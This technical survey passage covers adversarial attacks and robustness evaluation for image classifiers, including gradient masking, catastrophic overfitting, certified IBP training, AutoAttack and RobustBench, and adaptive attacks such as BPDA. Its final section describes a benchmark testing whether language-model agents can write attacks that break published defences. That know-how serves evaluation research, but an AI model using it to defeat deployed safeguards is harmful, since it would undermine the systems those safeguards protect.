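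Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with FAB and with the boundary-following attack by Brendel and colleagues, which always starts from a point in another class. The table gives the median size of the ℓ1 perturbations on 1,000 MNIST images. For the "best per image" rows, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times on every image with different settings or starting points and kept the smallest perturbation.

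| Network and settings | FAB | Boundary-following attack | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, best per image | 3.08 | 5.81 | 2.95 |
| PGD-trained, same for all images | 225.7 | 49.83 | 4.18 |
| IBP, best per image | 109.4 | 5.44 | 1.96 |
| IBP, same for all images | 312.3 | 46.99 | 4.99 |

On the PGD-trained network, FAB's median varies by a factor of 73 depending on its settings, and with the right settings it nearly matches FMN's. On the IBP network, FAB's median was 109.4 even with its best settings. The boundary-following attack did far better there, which suggests that starting from another class helps on this network. But that attack's median was 46.99 with fixed settings, which shows that starting from another class isn't enough by itself. FMN's best results combine six settings with two starting points, so they don't show how much the second starting point contributed.

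The IBP network comes from the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP. It may be the same network as in the ALMA study, since FAB's medians are so close (109.4 and 110.96). If it is, the best upper bound on its median distance is about 1.96 rather than 3.50. The PGD-trained network's median is probably also lower than FMN's 2.95, because PDPGD with 100 starts reduced accuracy to 37.8% at an ℓ1 budget of 2.5, so more than half of the images had an adversarial example within that distance.

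### Attack code and query budgets

Comparisons like these depend on the code as well as the algorithm. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They allowed each implementation 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward and backward passes, and otherwise kept almost all default settings. They also recorded the best adversarial example each attack found during its run, because some implementations return only the last one.

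Their score compares each attack with the best result for each image across all the attacks:

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined attacks break every image. A is the area under an attack's curve of accuracy against budget, from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the combined attacks. This area equals the average distance if failures and distances above ε₀ count as ε₀. In the ten-image example, ε₀ is 80, and the averages are 40 for attack A, 27.3 for attack B and 12 for the two combined. Attack A therefore scores (80 − 40)/(80 − 12) = 59%, and attack B scores 78%.

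The hardest image strongly influences this score. If attack A had found a change of 20 for image 10 instead of 80, ε₀ would fall to 20 and A's score would drop to 36%, even though A had improved. The score is useful for comparing attacks on the same network, but less useful for comparing one attack's results across networks.

The same attack can score very differently in different software libraries. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code averaged 90.9% and the ART library's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues ran Auto-PGD at a series of perturbation budgets to find the smallest that worked, as in the ALMA study. They traced the gap to the default number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the queries before the search reached the smaller budgets, so restarts can make a result worse when the total number of queries is fixed.

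They also found programming errors. The original code for the boundary-following attack crashes unless every image is misclassified after the first step, which may be why Rony and colleagues couldn't include it in the ALMA study. A broken attack can still appear to work. On a CIFAR-10 network from the CROWN-IBP paper, one version of the boundary-following attack had a 61% success rate without computing any gradients, almost certainly because the network misclassifies that share of images without an attack.

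The next table gives the success rate and then the score, both in per cent, for five ℓ1 attacks on four of the CIFAR-10 networks. The third network uses the defence by Xiao and colleagues, against which Square Attack had done much better than gradient-based attacks.

| Attack | Undefended | CROWN-IBP paper | Xiao and colleagues | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 100, 96 | 99, 91 | 100, 90 | 100, 97 |
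| FMN | 99, 97 | 91, 75 | 100, 91 | 100, 95 |
| EAD | 100, 82 | 100, 61 | 100, 83 | 100, 86 |
| ALMA | 100, 97 | 100, 55 | 100, 17 | 100, 96 |
| FAB | 95, 83 | 98, 74 | 96, 2 | 98, 88 |

Every attack scores at least 82% on the undefended and adversarially trained networks. On the network with Xiao and colleagues' defence, FAB has a success rate of 96% but a score of 2%, which is even more extreme than its result on the MNIST CROWN-IBP network. ALMA, which did well on MNIST, is among the weaker attacks on the two middle networks. An evaluator choosing an attack by its results on undefended networks could easily have picked ALMA.

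PDPGD is the most consistent of the five attacks, but a score of 90% is relative to the other attacks in the comparison. AttackBench has no gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, so if gradient masking causes every included attack to miss an adversarial example, the miss doesn't lower any of their scores.

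## Single-step adversarial training: masking, and interval bounds as a remedy

PGD training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, because each batch needs ten gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights. Single-step training takes only about twice as much. It uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. This often works for many epochs and then suddenly fails, which is called catastrophic overfitting. After that, FGSM barely lowers the network's accuracy, but PGD reduces it to almost zero.

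### A collapse in 75 updates

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks one such run on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of run and saved the weights every 25 updates. The drop took only 75 updates. In a second set of measurements, taken 100 updates apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only the clean and FGSM accuracies would have thought training was going well. A short PGD attack would also have missed the failure, since three steps of 2/255 left up to 86% accuracy on a network that ten steps broke.

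Gomes tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained with FGSM at 8/255, one of which had collapsed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and all attacks use the training budget.

| Attack | Healthy network | Collapsed network |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 67.0 | 78.0 |
| Single step | 33.5 | 73.0 |
| PGD | 27.5 | 0.0 |
| SPSA (black-box) | 40.0 | 2.0 |
| AutoAttack | 26.0 | 0.0 |

On the collapsed network, SPSA does far better than the single-step attack, which is a clear sign of masking. But PGD succeeds on every image, so an attack can still find adversarial examples by following the gradient in small enough steps. This makes the usual collapse easier to detect than the unstable TRADES runs, where masking also weakened ten-step PGD.

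Pan reports one exception, a collapsed run that kept high accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images but lost its robustness on the test set.

### Lost local linearity

If the loss were linear across the whole budget, FGSM would find the worst perturbation exactly. It fails when the gradient changes direction within the budget.

An invented example with two pixels shows how. Measure each pixel's change in units of the budget, so that δ₁ and δ₂ lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that the loss changes by

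0.3δ₁ + 0.1δ₂ − δ₁δ₂.

At the clean image the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), so FGSM raises both pixels to the limit, which lowers the loss by 0.6. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget also starts by raising both pixels, but after one step the gradient for the second pixel is negative, so PGD lowers that pixel from then on. The loss is only 0.39 higher than at the start after three steps, but 1.2 higher after six, when PGD reaches (1, −1). A very short PGD attack therefore misses most of the increase in loss.

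A network trained on FGSM perturbations can lower its training loss by making the product term larger, without becoming more robust. To check for this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the two gradients became almost perpendicular.

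Both changed in the same epoch, so the timing doesn't show which caused the other. A network with only four filters gives better evidence. It also collapsed, and one of its filters had become an edge detector that amplified noise, so small random changes to the image switched on many of its ReLUs. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the collapse to a single filter in deep networks, but GradAlign, their penalty on poor alignment, prevented it there too, even at a budget of 32/255. Training with GradAlign took about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

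Local linearity also explains why a popular remedy works only at small budgets. Starting FGSM from a random point raised the largest budget without a collapse from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. The random start makes the average perturbation about 11% shorter in ℓ2, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion dropped the random start and simply shortened the step to 7/255, they got 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with the random start. (Both figures come from runs that they stopped early.)

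Training doesn't undo the damage because returning to robust weights would barely change the training loss. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which stayed robust through the collapse. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while the model lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another account, treating the collapse as trigger overfitting, similar to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a pattern planted in its training images. This is plausible because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. The account is also compatible with lost linearity, since a network could both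 respond to such a pattern and have a sharply curved loss.

Single-step training can now do about as well as multi-step training if it avoids the collapse. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images drops more than 8 points below its best value. With this rule and two extra penalties in the loss, four CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 50.49% for multi-step PGD training with weight averaging. Without the resets, two of four runs collapsed and the average was 29.1%.

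Pan's comparison also shows why averages over runs should be read with care. The single-step method ELLE averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack (standard deviation 25.27 points) and 39.77% under a second strong suite (standard deviation 12.77 points). For every other method, the two suites' averages differed by less than 0.2 points.

### Mixing an attack with interval bounds

Pure IBP training can't overfit to an attack because it doesn't use one, but it lowers clean accuracy a great deal. Several newer methods combine it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of two losses,

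L = (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP,

where L_adv is the cross-entropy at the perturbed image that an attack found, and L_IBP is the worst-case loss from interval bounds. At α = 0 this is ordinary adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is pure IBP training. The attack can only underestimate the true worst-case loss and the bounds can only overestimate it, so a value of α in between may come closer than either. The mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, so a certificate has to come from a separate proof after training.

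SABR instead runs an attack and then computes interval bounds over a small box of radius αε around the result, moving the box if necessary to keep it within the budget. With ε = 8/255 and α = 0.25, a pixel that the attack raised by the full 8/255 gets a range from 4/255 to 8/255 above its original value. At α = 0 the box shrinks to the attacked image, and at α = 1 it fills the budget.

A third method, Exp-IBP, multiplies the losses instead of adding them:

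L = L_adv^(1−α) · L_IBP^α.

In the two-pixel network from the section on certificates, at a budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation gives a loss of 0.64 and interval bounds give 0.74. With α = 0.5, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP both give about 0.69. The choice between them matters in deep networks, where interval bounds grow from layer to layer. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) measured an average IBP loss of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ on an untrained 18-layer network at a budget of 24/255 in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. Even with a weight of 10⁻⁸, the IBP term in MTL-IBP would exceed 10⁸, while Exp-IBP with α = 0.02 would multiply the attack's part of the loss by only about 2.1. MTL-IBP training avoids the most extreme values by raising both α and the budget gradually from zero.

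### Interval bounds against the collapse

Researchers normally choose α to certify as many images as possible. De Palma and colleagues instead chose it to maximise accuracy under attack, mainly for Exp-IBP, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They also tested MTL-IBP and ForwAbs, which needs less computation and penalises an estimate of the width of the interval bounds. The estimate leaves out the ReLUs and multiplies the input ranges by the absolute weights of every layer. In the two-pixel network, the estimated widths of the two logits add up to 0.8, compared with 0.7 for IBP.

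With plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, all three methods could prevent the collapse at 8/255 and 24/255. De Palma and colleagues chose the settings using the test set, so these runs show only that prevention is possible.

For their main experiments they used N-FGSM, a stronger single-step method that first adds random noise of up to two or three times the budget. On the 18-layer network, the outcome depended on the dataset:

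- On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM collapsed at large budgets. All three methods prevented this and were much more robust than N-FGSM at 20/255 and 24/255, but less robust at 12/255.
- On CIFAR-100 they also prevented the collapse from 20/255 upwards, at a large cost in robustness at smaller budgets.
- On SVHN, N-FGSM did not collapse at any tested budget. Exp-IBP brought almost no benefit, and adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

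The settings came from the largest budget for each dataset, so tuning them separately would reduce some of the losses at smaller budgets.

Exp-IBP matched ten-step PGD training only on a small network. At a perturbation radius of 24/255 on CIFAR-10, a five-layer network reached 15.26% accuracy under AutoAttack with Exp-IBP and 15.28% with ten-step PGD. On the 18-layer network, Exp-IBP reached 13.67%, compared with 15.83% for ten-step PGD and 12.39% for five-step PGD.

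The next table gives results for a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a longer schedule. Each entry lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28, 37.76 | 62.38, 7.13 | 57.46, 0.23 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 79.81, 37.32 | 64.07, 18.19 | 49.31, 11.47 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 77.07, 40.14 | 58.44, 21.13 | 39.99, 15.14 |
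| Exp-IBP | 76.30, 38.44 | 31.30, 20.72 | 23.03, 14.79 |
| IBP | 39.37, 29.43 | 31.65, 21.72 | 23.51, 16.73 |

At 8/255, where there was no collapse to prevent, Exp-IBP has about one point less clean accuracy than N-FGSM. At 24/255, its accuracy under attack is close to that of ten-step PGD, but its clean accuracy is 17 points lower. Pure IBP has the best robust accuracy at the two larger budgets, but this is not a strong result, because a network that gave every image the same class would have 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, both clean and under any attack. A network with 23.51% clean and 16.73% robust accuracy has not learned much more than that.

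De Palma and colleagues chose α for robustness alone, so some of the clean accuracy may be recoverable. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 at 20/255, weaker settings reduced the collapse without a significant loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, even the robustness was poor, as Exp-IBP reached 3.25% under AutoAttack at 24/255, compared with 5.52% for five-step PGD.

The most direct evidence that the interval term prevents the collapse comes from networks that De Palma and other collaborators had trained for certification in earlier work. Training with only the single-step attack from those methods gave 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack on both MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best released networks with an interval term reached 94.02% and 36.50%, respectively. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training with the single-step attack alone did not collapse and reached 74.46%, compared with 69.33% for the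 best network with an interval term.

### Current certified networks on CIFAR-10

Published results for certified training often come from different training schedules and verifiers. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods under the same conditions and tuned each one. The table gives results, in per cent, from the 2025 version of this benchmark. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training.

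| Training | 2/255: clean | Certified | Attacked | 8/255: clean | Certified | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
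| EDAC | 89.18 | about 0 | 72.42 | 78.95 | about 0 | 42.48 |

The zeros are estimates, because Mao and colleagues stopped after the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

Mixing in an attack helps much more at the smaller budget. MTL-IBP certifies 8.42 points more than IBP at 2/255 but only 0.13 more at 8/255. The best α values reflect this, at 0.01 for 2/255 and 0.5 for 8/255.

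At 8/255, SABR and MTL-IBP appear slightly more robust than PGD training, mostly because the PGD baseline is weak. De Palma and colleagues got 40.14% robust accuracy from ten-step PGD training on a network with the same architecture. Pan's single-step networks reach about 50% at this budget with a larger architecture, so getting a certificate still means losing many points of both robust and clean accuracy.

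### What the remaining gap contains

At 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 3.28 points below its accuracy under attack, which leaves 328 test images neither certified as robust nor successfully attacked. The attack may have missed adversarial examples, the bounds may be too loose, or both.

Mao and colleagues also certified the 2/255 networks with methods that need less computation, and the results show how much of a gap loose bounds can cause. All figures are percentages of test images.

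| Training | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Branch-and-bound | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

With IBP bounds alone, the gap for MTL-IBP would be 67.07 points. Branch-and-bound proves that at least 63.79 of these come from loose bounds, so missed attacks account for at most 3.28. An evaluator with only the IBP bounds might have suspected severe masking, even though there was little or none.

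A branch-and-bound verifier would eventually settle each of the remaining images, but Mao and colleagues limited it to 1,000 seconds per image. A different verifier probably wouldn't settle many more, since the two they compared on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 images.

Even a complete answer would not measure masking under PGD alone. The attacked accuracies for the certified networks combine PGD with the verifier's own search for adversarial examples, so they already count as misclassified any images on which PGD failed but the verifier's search succeeded. Mao and colleagues say that this combination is only slightly stronger than AutoAttack on such networks, but they don't report how many images PGD missed. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) raised the same question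 about the gap between attacks and proofs. They identified three ways an attack can fail on a network that isn't robust: the loss is too close to zero, ReLUs switch during the attack, or the attack runs for too few iterations. Counting each kind of failure on the undecided images would be informative only after a longer verifier run had shown which of those images have adversarial examples.

### Smoother or flatter?

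Interval bounds could plausibly make the loss smoother, so that attacks work better, or switch off so many units that the gradient becomes too weak to guide an attack.

The evidence that they prevent catastrophic overfitting supports the first view, as does the small gap between accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy on pure IBP networks. In De Palma and colleagues' runs at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 29.43% and IBP certified 29.02% of the images, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples on at most 0.41% of them.

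Mao and colleagues also counted unstable units, the ReLUs that switch on or off when random noise within the budget changes the image. Each switch puts a kink in the loss. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable units as EDAC. Lee and Chandrakasan's results suggest that this could matter for single-step training, because switching units weakened the single-step attack FGSM much more than the iterative attack PGD on an undefended SVHN network. When they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function to compute gradients, accuracy fell from 49.74% to 39.69% under FGSM, but only from 4.06% to 3.79% under PGD.

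But counting unstable units can't settle the question, because a unit that is off for every perturbation within the budget is stable and passes on no gradient. A network with few unstable units may therefore be nearly linear or nearly flat.

The direct evidence for the second view is that IBP training switches units off. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that no certified method kept more units active at the larger perturbation budget than at the smaller one. They did not test whether this weakened attacks, and inactive units are not harmful in themselves. In a network with ordinary MNIST training, 57% of units are off on clean images. On MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.1, MTL-IBP switched off more units than IBP but had better clean and certified accuracy.

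The stronger evidence for masking comes from the earlier MNIST results, where Square Attack beat gradient-based attacks on IBP and CROWN-IBP networks and Carlini–Wagner almost completely failed on one of them. The gradient-based attacks failed most in ℓ2 and ℓ1, while the evidence for smoothing comes from ℓ∞ attacks within the training budget. The same network could therefore have a smooth loss inside that budget and masked gradients outside it, because interval training controls the loss only inside the budget, and successful ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks usually leave it.

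## Models that pass AutoAttack and fail an adapted attack

Square Attack exposed gradient masking in the unstable TRADES runs and in the MNIST networks because it doesn't use gradients. That check fails if a defence makes both gradient-based and black-box attacks miss adversarial examples that exist. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built such a defence from ordinary parts in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. One CIFAR-10 version kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an attack designed for it.

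### A front end that misleads gradients

The defence places a small convolutional denoiser, the front end, between the image and an existing classifier. A skip connection carries the image past the convolutional layers, so they only compute a correction to it. Boytsov and colleagues ran PGD adversarial training on the combined network but updated only the front end. They used a learning rate of about one millionth and trained for at most one epoch, whereas robust training on CIFAR-10 usually takes dozens. The correction stayed so small that the classifier kept almost all of its clean accuracy.

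To get around the front end, they changed how the attack computes its gradient. Let f be the front end and g(z) the gradient of the classifier's loss at an image z. By the chain rule, the gradient for the whole network is

J_f(x)ᵀ · g(f(x)),

where the matrix J_f(x) holds the front end's derivatives. Since f(x) is almost the same as x, the attack leaves out J_f(x) and follows g(x), but still tests the resulting images on the whole network. This is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced for defences with steps that have no useful derivative.

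The table gives the percentage accuracy of single networks with a front end. PGD used 50 steps and 5 restarts, and the perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
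| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97 | 96 | 85 | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 68 | 65 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 84 | 80 | 59 | 3 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 70 | 68 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 0 |

PGD lowered accuracy by only one to four points with the front end in place, although it reduced the same classifiers to 1% accuracy or less without it. The test sets had 500 images for each CIFAR dataset and 200 for ImageNet, so some figures are uncertain by up to nine points, which is far too little to affect the comparison with BPDA.

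Such a small correction can ruin the gradient. For example, a hypothetical front end could map a single pixel x to f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(5000x), which changes it by at most 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level. But the derivative is 1 + 5 cos(5000x), which is negative for about 44% of pixel values, and there the gradient points the wrong way. BPDA treats the derivative as 1, its average value. The trained front ends may mislead attacks in some other way, but the same approximation works on any front end that leaves the image almost unchanged.

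The result is surprising because this front end is fully differentiable and has skip connections, which normally make gradients more useful. Defences that mask gradients this strongly usually contain a step with no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression.

The single networks do show the usual warning signs of gradient masking. Square Attack fools them far more often than PGD does, and their accuracy under gradient-based attacks stays above zero even when the perturbation can be any size.

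### Why random ensembles also defeat black-box attacks

Boytsov and colleagues then built ensembles of three networks, with one network picked at random for every query. The next table gives the ensembles' accuracy in per cent. "Estimated gradients" is a black-box version of PGD that estimates the gradient from changes in the loss. The AutoAttack column combines Square Attack with a version of Auto-PGD that averages each gradient over repeated computations.

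| Ensemble | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | Estimated gradients | AutoAttack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, no front end | 92 | 2 | 76 | 66 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, front end | 91 | 89 | 74 | 64 | 70 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT, no front end | 97 | 1 | 78 | 64 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ViT, front end | 96 | 96 | 81 | 65 | 74 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT, no front end | 85 | 2 | 64 | 46 | – | – |
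| CIFAR-100, ViT, front end | 86 | 81 | 63 | 45 | 54 | 3 |

Random selection is enough to stop most of the black-box attacks, even without a front end. These attacks compare the outputs of successive queries, and two queries go to different networks two thirds of the time. Suppose the loss has a slope of 2 and the attack compares it at two points 0.02 apart, so the true difference is 0.04. If the queries go to different networks and one network's loss is 0.5 higher than the other's, the attack measures a difference of 0.54 or −0.46 and estimates a slope of 27 or −23.

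Square Attack makes the same kind of comparison when it decides whether to keep a square. It also stops at the first misclassification, even though the image may fool only one of the three networks. When the evaluator tests that image again, the ensemble may use a network that classifies it correctly.

PGD doesn't have to compare queries, because each gradient comes from one network. Networks with the same architecture share many adversarial examples, so PGD broke the ensembles that had no front ends. Adding a front end removes this weakness by making every network's gradient misleading. Averaging gradients reduces random noise, but it doesn't help much when all of them are misleading.

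AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only Auto-PGD with averaged gradients, so an evaluator who follows the package's suggestion to switch to it loses the black-box check. Boytsov and colleagues had to add the black-box Square Attack themselves.

AutoAttack can handle random selection when the gradients are good. Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three different architectures, with adversarial training and no front ends. Accuracy under PGD without averaging was 64% to 67%, well above the member networks' average of 30% to 52% when attacked separately. Under AutoAttack, the ensembles' accuracy was 29% to 47%, slightly below those averages.

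### Consequences for TRADES and IBP networks

Ordinary TRADES and IBP networks are deterministic, so randomness can't make black-box attacks fail on them. But Square Attack, a black-box attack, can still miss many adversarial examples on a deterministic network. Boytsov and colleagues put a front end before a single CIFAR-10 classifier that had been adversarially trained at 2/255. At a test budget of 8/255, AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks left 92.4% accuracy. Adding Square Attack lowered this to 41.0%, which revealed the masking, but adversarial examples made on the classifier without its front end lowered it to 15.2%. The accuracy measured with Square Attack was therefore at least 25.8 points too high.

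Agreement among standard attacks is therefore evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it. This matters less for IBP and CROWN-IBP networks within their certified budget, because the certificate limits how many errors the attacks can have missed. TRADES networks usually have no such certificate.

There are still good reasons to trust the AutoAttack figure for a regular TRADES network more than one for a front-end ensemble. TRADES changes only the training, so the finished network has no added component for an attacker to bypass. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also counts adversarial training among the few defences that have withstood adaptive attacks, although it lowers clean accuracy and doesn't protect against other kinds of change.

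### An adaptive attack, step by step

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is final, using everything known about it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen published defences. Most of the original papers already included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues greatly lowered the reported robustness of all thirteen defences.

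One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces the ReLUs in a network with a function that keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. If k is 1 and a layer has outputs of 3.00, 2.99 and 1.00, the layer passes on (3.00, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 3.01, the layer passes on (0, 3.01, 0) instead. Jumps like this throughout the network make the gradient nearly useless, which was the purpose of the design.

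Its inventors, Xiao and colleagues, reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255 for a CIFAR-10 network that combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues worked as follows:

1. They read the original evaluation and noticed that its attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Its black-box test used examples transferred from another network, which is often a weak attack.
2. They ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find errors by chance.
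3. They plotted the true class's lead close to clean images and found nearly flat stretches separated by sudden jumps.
4. Since the gradient describes only one flat stretch, they decided to estimate the slope over a wider area. They compared the loss at randomly perturbed images, using 20,000 perturbations for every step of the attack.
5. They followed this estimate for 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

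(The formula printed in the paper averages exact gradients at the perturbed images. That would leave out the jumps, so the comparison of losses described in the text is probably what they used.)

The attack needs about two million perturbed images for each test image, 400 times as many queries as Square Attack makes in AutoAttack. The idea is simple. Each step of a staircase is flat, but comparing heights several steps apart shows which way the stairs go up. The result also shows that the defence made adversarial training worse, since the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues, which has no such component, keeps 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget.

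This attack would not have broken another of the thirteen defences, which rejects an image if random noise changes its logits in an unusual way. PGD produced images that the network classified with unusually high confidence, while minimum-norm attacks produced images so close to a class boundary that noise easily changed their class, and the defence could detect both. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for images with the same logits as an ordinary image from another class, and averaged over the noise. This reduced the defence's detection rate from the reported 71.4% to 0%.

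Tramèr and colleagues sort their methods into six themes, such as attacking the full defence and choosing a different loss. The most common theme applies to only seven of the thirteen defences. They conclude that no single strategy would have been enough and that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), one reviewer questioned this conclusion. PGD with better settings had broken many of the thirteen defences, so the reviewer argued that an automated suite should have broken those too, and asked how many of the thirteen needed a careful adaptive attack. Another reviewer wondered whether black-box attacks could break them all, but accepted after the authors' reply that adaptive attacks do better than AutoAttack in many cases.

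### The case for a fixed suite

The strength of an adaptive attack depends on who designs it and how hard they try. If two defences face different attacks, one may have higher accuracy only because its attack was weaker. A fixed suite gives every network the same test, and anyone can run it.

AutoAttack also corrects many overestimates of robustness with little effort. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic networks without tuning it for any of them. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported on all but one, and more than 10 points lower on 13. For the 46 networks in their main comparison, the reductions total about 450 percentage points, but the median was only 3.9 points, and eleven networks account for three quarters of the total. Nine tests of randomised defences add another 194 points.

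An adaptive attack need not take long. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) recorded every keystroke of an attack that took two and a half hours, from first looking at the code to breaking the defence, and called that typical. But Carlini had already broken many defences, and researchers who test their own defence usually have less practice and less reason to want the attack to succeed.

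AutoAttack can be run first to catch the common mistakes, which leaves more time to design adapted attacks for the defences that pass it.

### How RobustBench handles doubtful results

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test but limits which networks it accepts. Croce and colleagues exclude three types:

- networks whose gradient with respect to the image is generally zero, for example because they round the pixels, since gradient-based attacks can't work on them;
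- networks with random components, because their answers vary between runs and the randomness makes both gradients and black-box estimates noisy;
- networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because computing gradients through it is difficult or very expensive.

The front-end ensembles break the second rule, but a single network with a front end breaks none, because it is differentiable and deterministic and has no optimisation loop.

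For networks that meet the rules, AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level left by the gradient-based attacks. Croce and colleagues introduced this warning because of the k-Winners-Take-All network by Xiao and colleagues whose accuracy fell much further when Square Attack was repeated. The single front-end networks would also trigger it, as would most of the MNIST networks in Croce and Hein's comparison if RobustBench covered MNIST. A defence that stops Square Attack and the gradient-based attacks equally well would not trigger the warning.

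If an entry has a warning, the leaderboard marks it as potentially unreliable. A separate column lists the best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. Submitters need a public paper and must give the maintainers access to the trained weights so that the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers can list a network temporarily without its weights, but they mark it as unverified.

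RobustBench still took this approach in June 2025, when its website described adaptive attacks as very useful but time-consuming and said they "cannot be standardized by definition". It invited researchers to submit them, especially for entries with a warning. It also accepted networks with certified training, including one on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard from the CROWN-IBP paper.

### AI agents that write attacks

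Tramèr and colleagues' claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated concerns fixed procedures. An AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes an attack for it isn't limited to one strategy. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write such attacks. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both this benchmark and the 2020 study.

The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course on attacking defences. The agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return adversarial versions of them. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on these versions is less than half of its clean accuracy.

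That criterion is hard to meet when the defence works. On the released TRADES network for CIFAR-10, an agent would have to push accuracy below 42.46%, more than ten points lower than AutoAttack does. We therefore learn little about an agent from its failures on genuinely robust networks. If a defence has no real robustness, an agent can meet the criterion while missing many adversarial examples.

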